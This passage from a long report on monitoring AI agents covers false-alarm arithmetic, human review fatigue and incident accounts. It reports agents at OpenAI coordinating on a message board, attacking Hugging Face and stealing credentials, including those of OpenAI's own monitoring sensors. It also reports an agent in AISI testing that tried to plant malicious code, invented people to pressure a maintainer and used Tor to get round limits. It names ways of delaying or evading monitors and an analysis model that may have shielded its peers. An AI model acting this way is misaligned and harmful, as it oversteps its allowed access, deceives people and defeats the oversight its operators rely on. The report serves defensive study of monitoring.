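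With 100 harmless conversations for each malicious one, the monitor could still detect 85% of attacks, but its false positive rate rose to 4.3%. At the same detection rate, the standard monitor's false positive rate was 9.0%. Brown and colleagues found that the advantage of comparing accounts shrinks as harmless traffic grows very large. Even in their larger test, the proportion of attacks was probably far higher than in a real service. If 1 run in 100,000 is malicious, as in the calculation with the four commands, attacks are about a thousand times rarer than in that test.

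The test also treated all hacking exercises as forbidden and ordinary programming as allowed. This made conversations easy to label, but a real service has to allow authorised security work.

Six people who knew exactly how the monitor worked then spent two months trying to defeat it. They found that they could delay the second model's review by scattering related requests over several groups, and that ambiguous requests could stay in the monitor's memory too long and cause false alarms. Brown and colleagues changed the monitor in response but acknowledge that a determined attacker can still hide evidence and complete part of a task.

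Neither Brown and colleagues nor Azarafrooz tested an attack like the one on Hugging Face, in which hundreds of agents organised the work among themselves. A monitor might do better against such an attack, since the agents' messages would link their transcripts and provide direct evidence of the plan. But a monitor that grouped transcripts by assigned task might do worse, because agents with unrelated assignments joined the same attack.

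Their tests also assume that one organisation holds all the records. Kothamasu and colleagues point out that an attacker can use different models for different parts of a task. If those models belong to different companies, each company may see only one or two harmless requests. The victim's system logs may then be the only place where all the steps are recorded.

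## False alarms, missed alarms and the decision to stop an agent

An alarm helps only if somebody has time to investigate it and is willing to act on what they find. When attacks are rare, even a very accurate monitor raises far more false alarms than true ones, which leaves less time to investigate each alarm. Stefan Axelsson, a computer security researcher, analyzed this problem in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000). The fallacy is to judge an alarm by the detector's accuracy and ignore how rare attacks are.

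Axelsson imagined a network whose computers write a million log records a day, 20 of them produced by intruders. A detector that caught all 20 and wrongly flagged 1 in 100,000 harmless records would raise about 10 false alarms a day, so a third of its alarms would be false. Axelsson concluded that an intrusion detector's usefulness depends mainly on how well it avoids false alarms, since a high detection rate can't make up for too many of them.

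### One million runs

Suppose a company's agents complete 1,000,000 runs, of which 10 are malicious, and a monitor has a detection rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 0.1%. The monitor flags 9 malicious runs and about 1,000 of the 999,990 harmless ones. Its precision is therefore about 9 in 1,009, or 0.9%.

A reviewer who spent ten minutes on each flagged run would need about 168 hours to read them all, which is more than four working weeks. That comes to nearly 19 hours for each malicious run found, and one malicious run would still go undetected.

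A better detection rate would hardly help, because catching all 10 malicious runs would raise the monitor's precision only to 1%. For half of its alarms to be genuine, the monitor could flag at most 9 harmless runs, a false positive rate of about 1 in 111,000.

Developers often publish error rates for single tool calls, but an agent can make many calls in one run, so the chance of at least one false alarm per run can be much higher. Apollo Research's *Announcing Watcher Live* advertises a monitor for coding agents that catches 93% of high-severity failures and wrongly flags less than 1% of harmless tool calls. Suppose a harmless run contains 200 calls and the monitor's errors are independent. Even at 0.1% per call, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 18%. At 1% per call, it is 87%. Watcher blocks the suspicious action itself, so a false alarm may make the agent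 find another way to do the task instead of taking ten minutes of a reviewer's time. The error rates come from Apollo Research, which sells the product.

### Adding another check

The company could have a second monitor examine only the flagged runs and send a run to a reviewer if both monitors flag it. The table assumes that the second monitor detects 90% of malicious runs and has a false positive rate of 1%.

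| Arrangement | Malicious runs flagged | Harmless runs flagged | Precision | Review time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One monitor | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% | 168 hours |
| Both must agree, with independent errors | 8.1 on average | 10 | 45% | 3 hours |
| Both must agree, but the second repeats half of the first's false alarms | 8.1 on average | 500 | 1.6% | 85 hours |
| Either can raise the alarm, with independent errors | 9.9 on average | 10,990 | 0.09% | 1,833 hours |

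Requiring both monitors to agree before raising an alarm reduces the review from a month's work to a morning's. It also means missing about two malicious runs instead of one. Anthropic accepted a similar tradeoff in Claude Code's two-stage check, which blocks fewer harmless actions than its first filter alone but misses more dangerous ones. Letting either monitor raise the alarm would miss fewer malicious runs, but would produce more alarms than the reviewers could handle.

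The gain depends heavily on how independent the two checks are. Two AI models that read the same transcript will often wrongly flag the same odd but harmless step, and both may accept the same plausible but false excuse. A check that uses different evidence is more likely to make different mistakes. In the build example, one monitor could flag the upload because the agent had only just discovered the directory, and the second check could be to ask the storage provider who owns the receiving account. That would clear many honest repairs, even if the transcript looked suspicious.

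### Alarms set off by ordinary AI use

The Hacker News' *When the Whole Company Adopts AI* (2026) reports that AI tools and agents set off roughly 73,000, or 0.43%, of about 16.9 million security alerts at a range of large organisations. The number of AI-related alerts rose by 685% between February and June 2026.

The article classes 94.1% of the AI-related alerts as noise, 5.8% as risks and 0.02% as attacks. A risk here is an exposure that nobody has yet exploited, such as a coding agent running with its permission checks turned off. By these percentages, the 73,000 alerts included about 15 attacks. Spending ten minutes on every alert would have taken a person more than 12,000 hours, or about 800 hours per attack.

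Many false alarms occur because a rule correctly detects an action but can't determine the reason for it. If a coding agent reads stored credentials for a legitimate task, for example, detecting such reads more accurately would not remove the alert.

These numbers evidently come from a company that handles other organisations' alerts and benefits when readers worry about the number of alerts. The article appears under the news site's own name, but it describes alerts "as seen in our system" and says it has removed customers' names. It also warns that a team sized for today's AI alerts will be too small within three months. The company also decided which alerts were noise. Any attack it mistook for noise would make the noise look larger, and any attack that set off no alert would not appear at all. The article itself says that employees who paste documents into AI tools rarely trigger alerts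 on their computers, although this is one way data leaves a company.

The growth figure also needs caution because it started from a small number of alerts. An increase is still plausible, since Sophos found harmless agents setting off the same kinds of rules.

### Three alerts at OpenAI

Rare attacks and too many false alarms do not explain why OpenAI took so long to stop its agents. Wijk and colleagues put the number of agents launched in the July tests in the tens of thousands. About 700 of these attacked Hugging Face, so malicious runs were hundreds of times more common than in the worked example. At the error rates in that example, more than 80% of the monitor's alarms would have been genuine.

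OpenAI's report includes one sighting by staff and three alerts before the company connected its agents to the intrusion.

| Date | What came to light | How staff understood it | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | Not stated | No response reported |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool reported a port sweep, a systematic search for open connections | An ExploitGym test was using Artifactory as a message board and a route through the network | On-call staff advised that stopping the test was not required |
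| 5 July | An alert followed the failure of Artifactory | Somebody had gained administrator-level control of the service | Took it offline, revoked agents' credentials and rebuilt it; hacking tests resumed on 7 July |
| 19 July | A monitoring tool reported unusual calls to identity services | An ExploitGym run was responsible; evidence of a link to Hugging Face emerged the next day | Began stopping the runs about five and a half hours after the alert |

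On 27 June, the tool detected the sweep, and the responders traced it to the right test and even found the message board. The failure was in deciding what to do about it. OpenAI does not give the staff's reasons, but hacking is easy to explain during a test of hacking ability. Tracing the sweep to ExploitGym did not establish whether the test was supposed to involve it. An agent doing an ExploitGym task is supposed to break into one specified piece of software, not explore the company's research network.

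On 5 July, the responders recognised a serious compromise and acted the same day, but they mistakenly treated it mainly as a weakness in Artifactory. They closed the routes they knew about, and OpenAI reported the flaw to JFrog, which makes the software. That would have been a good response to an outside intruder, but the intruders were OpenAI's own agents, and the company was about to launch more of them. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not yet know about the message board or understand the importance of the agents' communication. Responders had found the board eight days earlier.

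The next failure was in detection. Agents reached the internet again just after midnight on 8 July, but OpenAI reports no alert until 19 July, eleven and a half days later, when the attack on Hugging Face was already over. OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, the day after Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe.

The alert on 19 July came at 12:03 UTC, just after five on a Sunday morning in San Francisco, where OpenAI is based. The other two alerts also came on a weekend, though OpenAI does not suggest that this affected the response. Responders began stopping the runs at 17:37. Meanwhile, agents stole more credentials and used them to read 956 stored secrets. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* points out that these secrets included credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's own security monitoring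 tool. A delay of a few hours can therefore weaken the defences as well as increase the damage.

The response continued after the runs ended. OpenAI blocked new ExploitGym runs by 20 July and reported on 23 July that it had shut down all work using that family of research models. It then found one more version still in use and shut it down on 29 July, ten days after the alert.

Axios fairly criticizes OpenAI for failing to act on several warning signs, and OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have led to an earlier response. Axios also concludes that OpenAI missed the signs, but staff noticed them in May and June, so better sensors alone would not have solved the problem. It is harder to judge how obvious the danger was at the time, because OpenAI does not say how many other alerts its staff were handling. This history rests entirely on OpenAI's own account, since Wijk and colleagues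 did not examine how the company investigated.

Stopping the test on 27 June might not have prevented the intrusion. Agents had gained administrator rights over Artifactory the previous evening, and the research model had trained during the weeks when the earlier board was open. The July agents escaped through a different flaw. Still, stopping the test would have given OpenAI a reason to examine the agents' behaviour before running it again.

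### A weekend at Hugging Face

Hugging Face, the victim, had to detect the same agents. It said in its 16 July disclosure that it used AI models to triage its security records, separating signals worth investigating from the daily noise, and that correlating several signals had exposed the intrusion. Each signal might have looked minor alone, but together they pointed to a compromise.

A more detailed account, Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), followed on 27 July. According to noze's summary, it is less flattering to the company, reporting that several layers of its defences produced signals during the attack, but that nothing connected them at the time and the alerts were given too low a severity.

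Both accounts can be true if the correlation came late. The agents first ran commands on a Hugging Face server on the afternoon of Saturday 11 July. Their last recorded action came about 46 hours later, on Monday, after the security team had cut off their network access. Hugging Face has since improved its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day, which suggests its weekend response had been too slow.

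The agents' traffic was also hard to interpret. They disguised its contents and sent it through well-known public services, whose names would not look suspicious. In the later investigation, a simple search of the logs recovered only a quarter of the secrets that Hugging Face found after decoding the data.

AI triage therefore found a real attack among real activity, but not fast enough to prevent the theft. That is a stronger result than a replay with mock data. However, Hugging Face does not report how many false alarms the system raised or how many other attacks it missed, so this one success can't establish its precision or detection rate.

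Hugging Face could interpret what it found more easily than OpenAI could, because once its staff knew that an outsider was running commands on their servers, they could rule out an internal test as the explanation.

False alarms then slowed the investigation. Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but the providers' safety filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker and blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, a model whose weights anyone can download, and ran it on its own machines. The company says the analysis then took hours instead of the usual days. It advises other organisations to have such a model tested and ready before an incident.

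### An alarm at the UK AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a similar incident two weeks later. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a hacking test of seven models. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and disabled the developers' cyber safeguards. The agents were supposed to attack a simulated network, but in 10 of 122 runs they also took unauthorised actions against real people or organisations.

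AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two in a single run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press a maintainer to approve it, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

The activity began on 25 July. On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security monitoring detected data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The agent was using Tor to get around some of the restrictions on GitHub, the site that hosted the software project. The use of Tor triggered the alarm, not the malicious code or the invented people. If the agent had made the same proposal over an ordinary connection, it might have gone unnoticed for longer.

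The team running the test began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and found the proposed code change. Within an hour of the alert, the team had ended all the runs and isolated the relevant machines. AISI then used automated tools and expert readers to search every run, which allowed it to count the other cases.

AISI's responders checked what the agent had been doing and found a real project among its targets, which was easier to act on than a port sweep inside OpenAI's own network. They could have explained the traffic as part of a hacking test, as OpenAI's staff seem to have done a month earlier. AISI's detection was still slow, at about three days, and AISI acknowledges that it relied on general security monitoring. It had no monitor designed to watch the test as it ran. Such a monitor might have flagged or blocked the actions sooner.

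A monitor of that kind would have had a much easier task than the one in the worked example. With 10 malicious runs among 122, a 90% detection rate and a 0.1% false positive rate would give a precision of about 99%. This strongly supports monitoring dangerous tests closely, even with a system that would produce too many false alarms across all of an organisation's work.

A team that can't investigate every live alarm may still be able to search old records. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 past test runs in which Claude might have gained internet access. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, a search of that size would produce about 141 false alarms, which would take roughly 24 hours to read at ten minutes each. Axios reports that Anthropic and Meta both later announced that their models had hacked real systems during testing.

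### OpenAI's rules for stopping

Besides its 30-minute target for notifying staff, OpenAI sets a second deadline for the most severe alerts, such as one about an agent crossing a critical security boundary. If the safety, security and research teams cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that such an alert is a false positive, OpenAI now expects them to pause the activity.

Under this rule, a severe alert leads to a pause unless staff can rule out the danger. On 27 June, the test continued, in effect, because nobody thought the evidence required a stop. The pause still depends on people, but OpenAI is working on a way to end tests automatically if the people it pages do not respond. It is also working on tools that can halt every run of a particular test or type of agent at once.

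If both steps had taken the full 30 minutes on 19 July, the pause would have come at 13:03, an hour after the alert and 100 minutes before the recorded theft of the credentials that agents used to read the 956 secrets. This comparison assumes that the deadlines would have applied to that alert, which came from a network security tool, but OpenAI describes them for its reasoning monitors.

The rule could also lead staff to repeat the mistake of 27 June. A tired responder who traces a port sweep to a familiar cause, such as a hacking test, could easily call it a false positive, although strictly it isn't one because the sweep happened. OpenAI should therefore require staff to show both where the behaviour came from and that the task authorised it.

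Another weak point is that the duty to pause applies only to the most severe alerts. OpenAI is developing a list of warning signs that require escalation, including unauthorised coordination between agents and attempts to get around a security boundary. The list would have covered the message board that staff saw in May. OpenAI also plans to specify who can pause work and who can approve restarting it, a decision that mattered a great deal on 7 July. It says its current reasoning monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face, but the page would have helped only if someone had then stopped the agents.

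### The price of stopping too often

Whether to stop an agent after an alarm depends on the chance *p* that the alarm is genuine, the harm *H* that stopping would prevent if it is, and the loss *C* from stopping needlessly if it isn't. Stopping is worthwhile on average when *pH* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*.

With the single monitor in the worked example, *p* is about 0.9%, so the harm prevented would have to be at least 111 times the harm a needless stop causes. If two independent monitors must agree, *p* rises to 45%, and the ratio need only be about 1.2. But a second check takes time, and a fast attack can finish while it runs. Pausing the agent first and checking afterwards avoids this problem when a pause does little harm.

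Pausing an agent during a test usually does little harm, mostly wasting computing time, but pausing one during live work can cause serious problems. An agent halted partway through a change to a customer database might leave some records in the old form and some in the new, so a needless stop could itself cause an outage. A company could reduce that risk by letting the agent finish any step that can't safely be interrupted while blocking everything else.

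The disruption from a false alarm also depends on how many runs it stops. In a test with 20,000 harmless runs, a monitor with a 0.1% false positive rate would raise about 20 false alarms. Pausing only the flagged runs would be a minor nuisance, but pausing the whole test each time would make it very hard to finish. However, stopping one agent may achieve little when hundreds are working together, as in the attack on Hugging Face, which continued after losing its leading coordinators. Halting an entire test should therefore require stronger evidence than stopping a single run, and signs that agents are cooperating should count heavily towards halting it.

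Frequent needless stops can also make people careless. Users of Claude Code approved nearly all the requests they saw, and staff who learn that almost every pause ends harmlessly may come to approve restarts just as readily.

Late stops have been far more disruptive than a short pause. OpenAI was still holding back some model work in late August, and Axios reports that this included delaying the release of its Astra model. AISI paused its highest-risk hacking tests after its incident. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), published on 1 October, says AISI had become able to resume most of its testing only that week, about nine weeks after the alert. By comparison, a hundred needless 30-minute pauses would total 50 hours.

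## What human reviewers can find in long records

An engineer approving an agent's commands sees them one at a time and may spend only seconds on each. A reviewer checking a finished transcript can take longer and read the run from the beginning. An investigator reconstructing an incident may have days or weeks, but also has more text than anyone could read. People fail at these jobs for different reasons. Approvers stop paying attention, reviewers rarely encounter what they are looking for, and investigators have to rely on AI models to find out what the records contain.

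### Approving commands

Most published figures on approval come from Claude Code. Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion* cites an earlier Anthropic figure that users approved 93% of requests, and argues that human approval was not working as designed. By August 2026 the figure had risen to 97%. Anthropic blames "approval fatigue", in which people gradually stop paying close attention to what they approve.

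A high approval rate is consistent with careful review. If 97 of every 100 requests are harmless, a perfectly careful user will approve 97% of them. Comparing responses to different kinds of request gives better evidence of whether users are paying attention. According to Anthropic, Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans they are shown but only 3% of requests to run a particular action. This shows that users do reject some kinds of request more often, although some of the gap has nothing to do with safety, since a user may reject a harmless plan because they want a different design.

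A plan is also easier to judge than a single logged action. In the build example, a plan to "compress the customer directory and upload it" would look strange when the task was to correct a version number. The upload request alone might show only a file name and an approved service.

Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 paid testers provides direct evidence of fatigue. The testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more requests. Auto mode's results did not change with session length.

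The same experiment shows how little the testers would have added to the automated check. Anthropic gives enough figures to work out the full comparison:

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught only 6 of the 116 dangerous commands that auto mode missed. If either the testers or auto mode could have blocked a command, together they would have stopped 89.6% of all dangerous commands, compared with 89.0% for auto mode alone. An engineer who knows the project might do better than these testers, but might do worse if told that a monitor has already cleared the command.

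Many users have reduced the number of approval requests they receive or turned them off. By June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without approval, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow practically anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks turned off.

Approval may be more useful when users are asked for it less often. If auto mode blocks an agent three times in a row, or twenty times in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. A request at that point is a sign that something unusual is happening, and the user should look at what the monitor blocked before approving anything else. Anthropic also designed the monitor never to approve some actions, such as sending secrets to an outside service. A user who wants such an action has to leave auto mode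 or run the command personally, which is harder to do by reflex than clicking "approve".

### Why reviewers miss rare cases

Psychologists studied this kind of failure long before AI agents existed. In *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948), Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer that moved around a dial in regular steps and report the occasional double step. They began to miss more double steps within the first half hour.

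People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, even in short tasks. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images, a task similar to screening luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. People who seldom find anything tend to give up each search sooner.

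That 1% is close to the rate reviewers would face in the earlier example of a million runs, where 9 of the monitor's 1,009 alarms were genuine. If the reviewers also missed 30% of the malicious runs they reviewed, they would find about six of the nine. Together, the monitor and reviewers would detect 63% of all malicious runs, compared with 90% for the monitor alone.

Automated advice can also lead people to miss events or make mistakes. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, gave some participants in a simulated flight task a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to announce an event, its users noticed the event 59% of the time, while participants without an aid noticed such events 97% of the time. Some users also followed the aid's wrong advice even when reliable instruments in front of them contradicted it.

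These results don't transfer directly to reading logs. A double step on Mackworth's dial lasted only a moment, but a transcript stays on the screen, and a reviewer can search it, reread it or ask a colleague. A malicious run also doesn't contain one obvious object, like a tool in a picture, and the reviewer may read the crucial command and still misunderstand it. The exact percentages are therefore a poor guide to reviewing agents, though the decline among Anthropic's testers is much like the one Mackworth found.

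Over-trust probably transfers better to human reviewers, because a reviewer with a long transcript will usually start from a monitor's summary. In the tests by Ben-Levi and colleagues, monitors often described a harmful action correctly and then accepted an innocent explanation for it. A hurried reviewer who read that explanation first could easily accept it too. It would be safer to show the reviewer the task, the relevant commands and their results before the monitor's verdict.

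People can still improve on a monitor's judgement. In *Reliable Weak-to-Strong Monitoring of LLM Agents* (2025), Kale, Zhang and colleagues tested people and AI monitors on the same agent runs, some of which contained a secret harmful task. The people discussed a run with the monitor, which then gave a new judgement. Sending people only the runs that the monitor had flagged worked best, and raised the detection rate by about 15% at a false positive rate of 1%.

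A company can measure how often its reviewers catch malicious transcripts by secretly adding known ones to their queue, much as airports insert images of weapons into luggage scans. Suppose it added 50 to the 1,009 alarms and the reviewers caught 35. Their estimated detection rate would be about 70%, although with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 56% to 81%. At ten minutes each, the added transcripts would take about eight hours to read. They would also make malicious cases more common in the queue, which might help the reviewers stay alert. But if the planted attacks were easier to recognise than real ones, the test would overstate the reviewers' detection rate.

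### What a random sample can show

Reviewers who read only what a monitor flags learn nothing about what it missed. To find out, they also have to read some transcripts chosen at random. But a random sample will usually contain no rare cases.

If 1 run in 10,000 is malicious, the chance that 300 randomly chosen runs include at least one is 1 − 0.9999³⁰⁰, or about 3%. The table shows how that chance grows with sample size. The third column assumes that reviewers recognise 70% of the malicious runs they read.

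| Runs read | Chance that the sample contains a malicious run | Chance that reviewers find one | Reading time at ten minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 3% | 2% | 50 hours |
| 3,000 | 26% | 19% | 500 hours |
| 10,000 | 63% | 50% | 1,667 hours |
| 30,000 | 95% | 88% | 5,000 hours |

A clean sample is also weak evidence of safety. If careful reviewers find nothing malicious in 300 random runs, they can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all runs are malicious. This upper limit is roughly three divided by the number of runs sampled. In a company with a million runs, a clean sample of 300 is compatible with almost 10,000 malicious ones.

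Reviewers can find more malicious runs by sampling risky runs more heavily. Suppose a filter that takes little compute picks out the riskiest 1% of runs, such as those that handled credentials or contacted an unfamiliar service, and this group includes half of all the malicious runs. In the group, 1 run in 200 would be malicious, so a sample of 300 would have a 78% chance of containing at least one. The filter would miss the other half, so the company should also keep reading a few runs from outside the group.

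Random sampling works much better when misbehaviour is common. About 700 of the tens of thousands of agents in OpenAI's July tests attacked Hugging Face. If there were 50,000 agents, 1.4% of them took part, and a random sample of 300 would have contained about four attackers on average, with a more than 98% chance of containing at least one. A small daily sample could therefore have revealed the attack if somebody had read it while the agents were still running. However, ten minutes would not have been enough to review transcripts this long.

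### Searching every transcript

A company looking for a few serious incidents may have to search all its records, and it will find only the incidents it recognises in the records it searches. Anthropic used AI agents to search the transcripts of about 141,000 past test runs and found three incidents in which Claude had broken into real systems. It published the incidents on 30 July.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the search had missed a set of transcripts, which the company noticed in August while assembling transcripts to share with METR. The set revealed a fourth break-in, by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 in January 2026. In all four cases, Claude had been told that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected.

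Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts, including many that had nothing to do with hacking. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, and picked out 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%. Claude reviewed all of these, which would have taken one person more than 750 working years at ten minutes per transcript. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity.

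That is a useful test of the search, but four incidents are too few to measure its detection rate. A search that caught only half of such incidents would still have about a 6% chance of finding all four. Anthropic also knew what these incidents looked like when it ran the new search. An incident it didn't know about might have left different signs, and Claude would not have read it if the first scan missed it.

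The episode is a good argument for outside review. Anthropic discovered the gap because it was preparing records for METR, which had not yet reported any findings from them.

### Hugging Face's reconstruction

Investigators of a known attack can search more easily because they know roughly when and where it happened, but they still have to turn thousands of small actions into an account people can follow. Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 actions, which would take a person 293 hours to read at one minute each. The reconstruction quoted by Schneier on Security groups these actions into about 6,280 clusters, averaging fewer than three actions each. At one minute per cluster, reading them would still take more than 100 hours.

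Hugging Face therefore had AI agents go through the entire log. The agents assembled a timeline, listed the credentials that the intruders had touched, and collected traces that could help identify the same intruders elsewhere. They also separated actions that had done real damage from decoys. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 for this work because commercial models refused to handle the attack commands. Running the model on its own machines also meant that the stolen credentials in the log did not have to leave the company.

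The reconstruction was good enough to guide the repairs, and OpenAI's evidence later supported much of it. It was less reliable about what the commands did not reveal. Hugging Face's first disclosure attributed the attack to an "autonomous agent framework", and its later account explained the goal of "the agent". Only OpenAI's transcripts showed that hundreds of agents had taken part and were mainly trying to learn about the scorer.

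The disclosure does not give an error rate for the AI analysis. Staff would have found some mistakes quickly, because they could check whether a particular credential or machine was affected. An action the model wrongly classified as a decoy would have been harder to find, because nobody would have had a reason to look at it again.

### Six days at OpenAI

Wijk and colleagues, a team of three with six days on site, had much richer records but an even greater problem reading them. Many of their roughly 1,300 transcripts ran to several million tokens, and the message board added more than 70,000 messages and files. Even if each transcript had only a million tokens, or about 750,000 words, one person reading 250 words a minute would need 50 hours to read one and more than 30 working years to read them all.

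Wijk and colleagues gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which often directed teams of other agents. By the final visit, OpenAI had raised the researchers' limit tenfold, to 400 million tokens a minute. At that speed, reading the imagined set of million-token transcripts once would take just over three minutes. The model's cybersecurity filters caused problems at first, as they had for Hugging Face, so OpenAI had to give the researchers access without them. Wijk and colleagues estimate that they used about $400,000 of model credits, or roughly $300 per transcript.

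The analysis agents made serious mistakes. One agent left a lot of data out of an early chart, and the investigators did not notice for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts.

The analysis agent made a more subtle error about the draft change that an agent had submitted to one of Hugging Face's private repositories, using stolen credentials and an innocent-sounding description. Its account did not make it clear that this was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators asked another analysis agent to review the case, it suggested that the first might have made the behaviour sound too worrying, because other agents on the message board had approved the change. It added that, as far as the submitting agent knew, the repository's owner might have approved it too.

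A second AI reader therefore did not correct the first one's bias, and would have made the account even more lenient. The model tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents it was reading about, so Wijk and colleagues worry that it may have chosen examples that made the agents seem better intentioned, or more impressive and organised than they were. The investigators believe a human researcher with the same instructions and enough time would have avoided most of the errors.

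The reviewers checked as much of the work as they could, but individual passages were hard to understand. In one message, an agent that was recruiting others for a risky experiment wrote "you are firstflagPOISONED so NO scoring value loss". To understand this, a reader has to know that the agents called themselves poisoned once they had seen a flag obtained in the wrong way, and that they assumed the scorer would fail a poisoned agent whatever it did next. The recruiter was therefore telling another agent that it had nothing to lose by sacrificing its own task.

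The analysis agents' reports were hard to check too. They came to well over a thousand pages and often did not highlight the most important findings. Spot checks are better at catching false statements than omissions, because an investigator can compare a quotation with the transcript but can't tell from the report that an important passage is missing.

For the same reason, Wijk and colleagues could not rule out that the model had deceived them. They did not notice it lying, but they were not confident that they would have. They had particular reason for concern because about 5% of the agents in the attack had also run on GPT-5.6 Sol. The model had already cooperated with other agents in activity it knew to be forbidden. Reading about that cooperation might have encouraged it to protect the other agents, which it could have done by leaving out the worst examples.

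This problem has less effect on the tests of the transcripts' completeness and timing, because the questions in those tests had definite answers. The anecdotes about the agents' reasoning depend more on what the model selected.

A model from another developer could provide a better check because it would not be reading about copies of itself, though it might share some of the same weaknesses. OpenAI could run an open-weight model on its own premises to avoid sending the transcripts to a competitor. Investigators could also plant a few invented passages, such as an agent openly planning to deceive its human overseers, and see whether the analysis agents reported them. Neither method would prove that a model was honest, but either could expose one that regularly left things out.

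### What the investigators could not ask

Other objections concern the terms of the inquiry. OpenAI chose the period, from 26 June to 13 July, and agreed seven questions with the investigators. OpenAI had itself added the question of whether the nature of the test had contributed to the agents' behaviour.

The investigators' scope excluded some of the most important questions, including how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. The agreement also excluded OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, and the company's own investigation and planned repairs. The inquiry therefore did not cover the staff's decision to let the test continue on 27 June, even though they made it during the period under review.

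The investigators also depended on OpenAI for their evidence. They could not search its systems and had to ask for data, and they could not question the research model that had done most of the work. OpenAI could remove any information that was not already public, and it withheld some details of how it had trained and used the research model. It also suggested changes to the report's structure, emphasis and tone, and the investigators made some of them. They took no payment, but OpenAI gave them the model credits for free.

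Wijk and colleagues disclose all this, as well as the pressure they felt. METR needs good relations with AI companies, and the investigators worried that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. They acknowledge that these concerns affected some drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their substantive conclusions. They also state that OpenAI removed nothing important to those conclusions except where the report notes it.

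Their conduct gives some support to this defence. They told OpenAI that the early transcripts were incomplete, and OpenAI invited them back twice and supplied far more. They also published the finding about falsified tool calls, which is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's own account. But their reply mostly concerns the accuracy of what they wrote, which can't make up for the questions OpenAI did not let them investigate.

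Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues more broadly against relying on METR. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had proposed in September 2026 that leading AI companies give outside evaluators such as METR ongoing access similar to an employee's, and had committed Anthropic to doing so. Gyges objects that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can withdraw any authority it has. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges argues that the independence rules for accountants would probably disqualify METR from auditing Anthropic.

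Gyges's point about authority concerns Anthropic, but it applies at least as strongly to the OpenAI inquiry, which took place entirely by invitation. The social ties are a reason for caution, though they do not show that any particular finding is wrong. A regulator with a legal right to the records could choose its own dates and questions, but it would still need a person or a model to read the records.

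### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Outside reviewers can also learn from material that a company withholds from the public. On 14 August 2026, Anthropic published a report on the risk that its models could cause catastrophic harm. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low".

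Three METR researchers, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), examined that part of the report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They thought Anthropic was probably right that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were still limited, rather than because Anthropic's safeguards or training had made the models safe. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

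Jurkovic and colleagues had read the internal version of Anthropic's report, and examples missing from the public version led them to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The public report could therefore have given readers too favourable a view of the monitors, even if every sentence in it was true. METR's review says that the missing examples suggest weaker monitoring, but does not describe them.

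The review was much more limited than the inquiry at OpenAI. Jurkovic and colleagues call it relatively lightweight. They worked only from the internal report, so they depended on the examples Anthropic had chosen and could not search the transcripts for others. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed parts of it, but it removed nothing, and Jurkovic and colleagues say Anthropic's comments did not change any of their conclusions.

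Giving reviewers deeper access can leave the public less able to check their conclusions. In November, METR published a study of a different subject, how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, for which it had seen far more confidential material. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. METR was free to publish its main conclusions, disclose that Anthropic had made the cuts and describe in general terms what was missing. But much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert who saw it might have reached a different conclusion.

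## What an agent's written reasoning adds to its commands

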